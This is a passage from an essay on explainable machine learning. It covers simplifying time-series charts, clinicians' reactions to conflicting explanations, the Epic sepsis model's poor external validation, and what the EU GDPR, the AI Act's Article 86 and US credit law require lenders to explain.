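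### Simplifying the curves

Some of the difficulty may come from the curves themselves, which most people can't read as easily as a photograph or a sentence. In *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) say that non-experts couldn't make use of the freedom an earlier tool gave them to explore a classifier. They propose redrawing each curve with a few straight lines.

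One of the four methods they tested starts with a straight line from the first reading to the last. It finds the reading furthest from the line, and if the gap is above a set limit, it keeps that reading and repeats the process on either side. In the earlier example, a patient's blood pressure was level except for a steady fall from 120 at hour 24 to 80 at hour 37. The method would keep the reading at hour 24 first and then the one at hour 37. Together with the first and last readings, that leaves four readings instead of 48 and makes the fall obvious.

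A simplified curve is misleading if the model would classify it differently from the original. Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore ran both versions through the model and measured how often the classifications matched, which they call loyalty. Anyone who can query a model can run this check. Across 28 datasets, their best method kept an average of 22% of the readings when 95% of the classifications had to match and 12% when 80% had to match. On four datasets with regular, repeating shapes, about 5% of the readings were enough for a 95% match.

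One experiment tested whether simpler curves are easier to learn from, using GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, instead of people. The model received four simplified examples of each class and then had to predict how the classifier would label new curves. Its best results averaged 82%, with 39% of the readings kept. It usually did worse with every reading or with very few. A best level somewhere in between is plausible, but a language model's difficulties with a chart may differ from people's. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many readings people need, or whether simplified curves help them at all.

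### Clinicians and conflicting explanations

Explanation methods often disagree, and simpler charts wouldn't help with that. Data scientists mostly deal with these disagreements by arbitrary rules. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units what they would make of such disagreements. The interviews used a prototype very similar to the hospital alarm, which warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's existing warning score.

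The clinicians saw two real cases, with the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the warning, while the second method didn't list it. In the other, both listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

This didn't trouble the clinicians much. "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]," said one senior doctor, who could think of many cases where different evidence led to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 said an alert should prompt them to review the patient, alongside everything else they know. If a nurse is going to examine the patient anyway, it matters less whether the screen shows blood pressure or breathing rate as the reason for the alert. Three clinicians worried, though, that ambiguous factors could confuse people.

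The clinicians tolerated conflicting explanations because they cared more about whether the alert was right, and both alerts in the interviews were. A nurse at bed 12 doesn't yet know whether the alarm is correct, and may be looking at the explanation to find out. If the alarm is false, two conflicting explanations could be a useful warning or could send the nurse looking for two problems that don't exist. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this situation, and recommend studying cases where the tool's prediction conflicts with the clinician's own reasoning.

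Twelve clinicians also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. An explanation can therefore gain their trust by being plausible, whether or not it is faithful. Some of their other requests would be easier to meet safely. They wanted trends in vital signs instead of single values, an indication of how certain the prediction was, and short explanations they could ignore when busy. Several of the heart specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed also wanted to see how values had changed over time.

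### From the laboratory to the ward

Most of the experiments took less than an hour and involved people with no professional stake in the answer. In the puzzle and LSAT experiments with separate groups, the researchers made the AI wrong 40% of the time, which gave people plenty of errors to catch. People who deal with an alarm for months may stop checking it if it is nearly always right, or stop responding if it is usually wrong. Rahman and colleagues' participants expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool, but a single interview can't test this. Eleven of them had used decision-support tools before, but none of those tools used AI.

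Interviews also record what people think they would do. The clinicians said they would consider each alert in the context of the whole patient, and they may well do so when they have time. Spillner and colleagues had assumed their participants would read the explanations in detail, but dropped that assumption after looking at the recorded times.

Laboratory studies usually count correct answers and ignore how long people take to reach them. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to respond after extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen. This delay hardly matters when someone is guessing a stranger's income, but a nurse who spends longer on one patient's alarm has less time for other patients. To measure the net effect, a hospital would have to give explanations to some wards and only the alarm score to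 others, then compare how quickly staff responded and what happened to the patients.

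## What use in practice and the law show

Experiments can measure how much explanations help people who are required to look at them. In organisations, the engineers who built the model have been the most likely to look at its explanations.

### Who uses explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists who didn't use explanation methods yet, and most of these struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs. Some wanted to know whether a change in the incoming data affected features that the model relied on, and those in finance had to get their models through internal audits.

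The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Attributions were the most common type, and Shapley values were the most common attributions. Nobody reported putting a global method into use.

The paper lists eight of these uses. In five, engineers received explanations of models, including a smile detector and a model of access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. In the other three, the explanations went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight went to a borrower, a patient or anyone else assessed by the model.

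The organisations evaluated explanations for the loan officers, analysts and moderators by completeness, a test that exact Shapley values always pass. But a complete attribution may not show which way the output would move if an input changed, so passing is very weak evidence that a loan officer can use the explanation.

Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. They usually treated their own experts' judgement as correct, and the explanations often contradicted it. Some explanations took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations might have helped outsiders reconstruct private data. Many organisations also hadn't decided what they wanted explanations for, and in some, providing them had become a formality.

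It makes sense that engineers were the main users. They can rerun the model, inspect the training data and retrain, so a misleading explanation does them little harm. They hope to find faults like a text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", which was found using LIME. But the interviews are seven years old, and most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to one group, the Partnership on AI. Interviews also can't show whether the explanations were faithful or improved the models.

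More recent research on hospitals is mostly about whether staff would accept AI tools. In *Bridging the Gap*, Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 papers on introducing AI decision support into clinics. Twenty-two were about the views of staff and other people affected, and only three tested whether introducing a system was feasible. They note that few of the algorithms researchers develop reach practice, and conclude that research on how to introduce them is still at an early stage.

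Peek and colleagues summarise an earlier review, not about AI, of 48 studies of rule-based systems in primary care. These systems follow rules written by experts, so the reason for an alert is usually easy to find. The greatest barrier to using them was still the extra work. Nurses might therefore not use the hospital alarm even if its explanations were perfectly clear, and explanations that took long to read could make things worse. Peek and colleagues excluded papers that only measured effects on patients' health, so their review can't show whether explanations help patients.

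### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Researchers found a well-known failure of a hospital alarm without using any explanation method. Epic, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals, also sold them a proprietary model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Of those stays, 2,552 involved sepsis.

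At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The chance that a stay with sepsis had a higher score than a stay without it was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught, and those 183 are the patients an alarm could help most.

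Explanations probably wouldn't have revealed the most serious of these problems. A nurse sees an explanation when an alarm sounds, and 1,709 patients with sepsis never set one off. Even with an explanation for every score, testers would have needed to know which patients had sepsis to calculate the share of missed cases, and with that information they could have calculated it from the scores alone.

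An attribution might have exposed a different fault. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises because of the order. Nurses who kept seeing "antibiotics ordered" at the top of the list would probably have noticed this. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show why the model did badly. A hospital that suspected the problem could have checked by querying the model twice, with and without the order in the record.

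According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 so that it relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Wong and colleagues tested the older version in one hospital system, so their figures may not hold elsewhere. No one compared the alarm with a version that came with explanations, so we can only guess what an explanation would have changed, though I think the point about silent alarms holds for any alarm.

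### What a refused customer must be told

Hospitals, nurses and patients all want alarms to be correct. A person refused credit is more likely to have interests that conflict with the lender's, and much of the law on explanations is meant for people in that position.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded that there was no general right, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to settle what companies had to tell people. The court settled much of this in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

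An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that her credit score was in fact good. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, and another asked the CJEU what the company had to do to comply.

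The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the answer:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it isn't concise or intelligible.
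- If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The example of a hypothetical lender shows how far explanation methods could meet these requirements. The lender's model subtracts 0.05 from an applicant's score for each late payment and adds 0.01 for each year of credit history. Applicants need a score of at least 0.50 to get a loan. The average applicant has one late payment, nine years of history and a score of 0.61. One applicant has three late payments, two years of history and a score of 0.44, so the lender refuses the application.

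The attributions are −0.10 for late payments and −0.07 for the short credit history. They show which data the lender used and which counted more. A counterfactual shows what would have led to approval, which the attributions don't. With one late payment instead of three, the score would have been 0.54. But this counterfactual leaves out credit history, which the lender also used. Giving the applicant both the attributions and the counterfactual, with a sentence or two about how the score works, would probably come close to what the court requires.

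This is harder with a black box. Conditional Shapley values can credit data the model ignores, and so misidentify which data the company used. A LIME explanation describes a surrogate model that the company never applied to anyone. Interventional Shapley values and counterfactuals are better candidates because they describe what the model itself does, though neither describes the whole procedure.

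The judgment sets out what a company must explain to a customer. It can't show whether customers understand such explanations or succeed in overturning decisions.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

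The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could also cover cases where a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at a score. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

An attribution could help explain the main elements of the decision. Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual shows the system's role, such as whether the employee could overrule the score and how often that happens. The bank can describe that role without any explanation method.

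The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the one that built it. A bank that pays to query another company's model would need either that company's help or a model-agnostic method.

Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) points out that credit assessment is high-risk. Article 86 excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, so it probably doesn't cover forecasts of power grid load. The patient in bed 12 may also have no right under Article 86, because the Act generally deals with AI in medical devices through its rules on regulated products, which are in a different annex.

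It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 wasn't postponed, so on paper it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed. In December 2026, a bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet, and a customer could argue that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

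Older systems may remain outside the AI Act for longer. According to the copy of the amended law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says companies can keep selling copies of the same type and model under this exemption as long as the design stays the same. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a bank could use an old credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act.

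Customers would still have their GDPR rights when the decision was fully automated. Those rights could also change. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that the European Parliament was still considering a second regulation that would amend the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons, often from a standard list that includes reasons such as balances too high compared with credit limits. The regulation makes no exception for models that are too complex to explain.

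An attribution suits this rule better than a counterfactual, because the lender can use it to list the inputs that lowered the score most. For the invented applicant, late payments would come first and the short credit history second.

But the order depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the people the lender approves average 0.4 late payments and 17 years of history. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.13 for late payments and 0.15 for the short history, so the short history now comes first. Only the comparison group has changed, and both calculations are correct. The applicant would see both reasons here, but with 20 inputs and room for four reasons, the comparison group could determine whether a reason appears at all.

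A counterfactual such as "one late payment instead of three" is specific, but it needn't involve the principal reason. The lender could just as truthfully say that eight years of credit history would have been enough, since that would raise the score to exactly 0.50.

Models that read an account's history as a time series raise a further problem, because a score for the balance in month 17 is specific in a sense but would mean little to an applicant. "Your balance has risen steadily since March" would be a much better reason, but the lender would need a method that scores segments or trends to produce it.

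### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues think this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a customer to contest its decision has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to argue with.

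If the invented lender suspected that its records of late payments contained errors, it could, without lying, offer the counterfactual about credit history instead. The applicant would then have no reason to check the late payments.

To find out how much choice a company has, Bordt and colleagues ran several small experiments on standard datasets.

| Data | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
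| Income | Four attribution methods on one model and one person | Markedly different attributions |
| German credit records | Counterfactuals for one person at a time | More than 100 for each person |
| German credit records | Boosted trees and logistic regression | Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for the first model worked for the second |
| Diabetes | Linear regression and a random forest | The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their Shapley values could differ even when they agreed |
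| Breast cancer | Linear regression and a random forest | Many counterfactuals that changed a single input for the first model, none for the second |
| Breast cancer | A model with 96% accuracy and the same model trained on random labels | Shapley values that were hard to tell apart |

The results for pairs of models matter most for the law. A regulator could require every lender to use the same explanation method, settings and comparison group, which would remove much of the freedom described in the first two rows. But a lender could still choose whichever of two equally accurate models gave more convenient explanations, and an outsider would find it hard to object.

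Bordt and colleagues add that checking explanations doesn't help much. An examiner has to be able to query the model to know whether an explanation matches it. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates for different groups on data the examiner has chosen. Even an examiner with the source code and training data couldn't say which of several plausible explanations was correct. If society isn't willing to give companies this much discretion, they see no solution except to forbid black boxes for the decisions in question.

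Their argument is strong where a company picks the explanation and nobody can check it. It is weaker for counterfactuals than for attributions, because counterfactuals are easier to check. If a lender tells an applicant that they would have been approved with one late payment instead of three, an authority that can query the model can test that claim in seconds. To test "late payments contributed −0.10", the authority would first need to know the attribution method and the comparison group.

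Explanations can also help an examiner who can send queries. As in hospital testing, an explanation can suggest where to start, even if it comes from someone with an interest in the result. Most refused customers can't send queries, so their alternative to an imperfect explanation is often no information. The consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no idea why a company made them.

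Günther and colleagues partly answer Bordt and colleagues with their theorems, though the reply isn't independent because the two papers share two authors. They attribute the trouble more to the complexity of the models than to bad explanation methods, and suggest reporting a model's complexity. If a lender stated the maximum depth of its decision tree with each refusal, few applicants would know what to do with that number, but a court or supervisory authority could use it, and could check it if the lender had to hand over the model.
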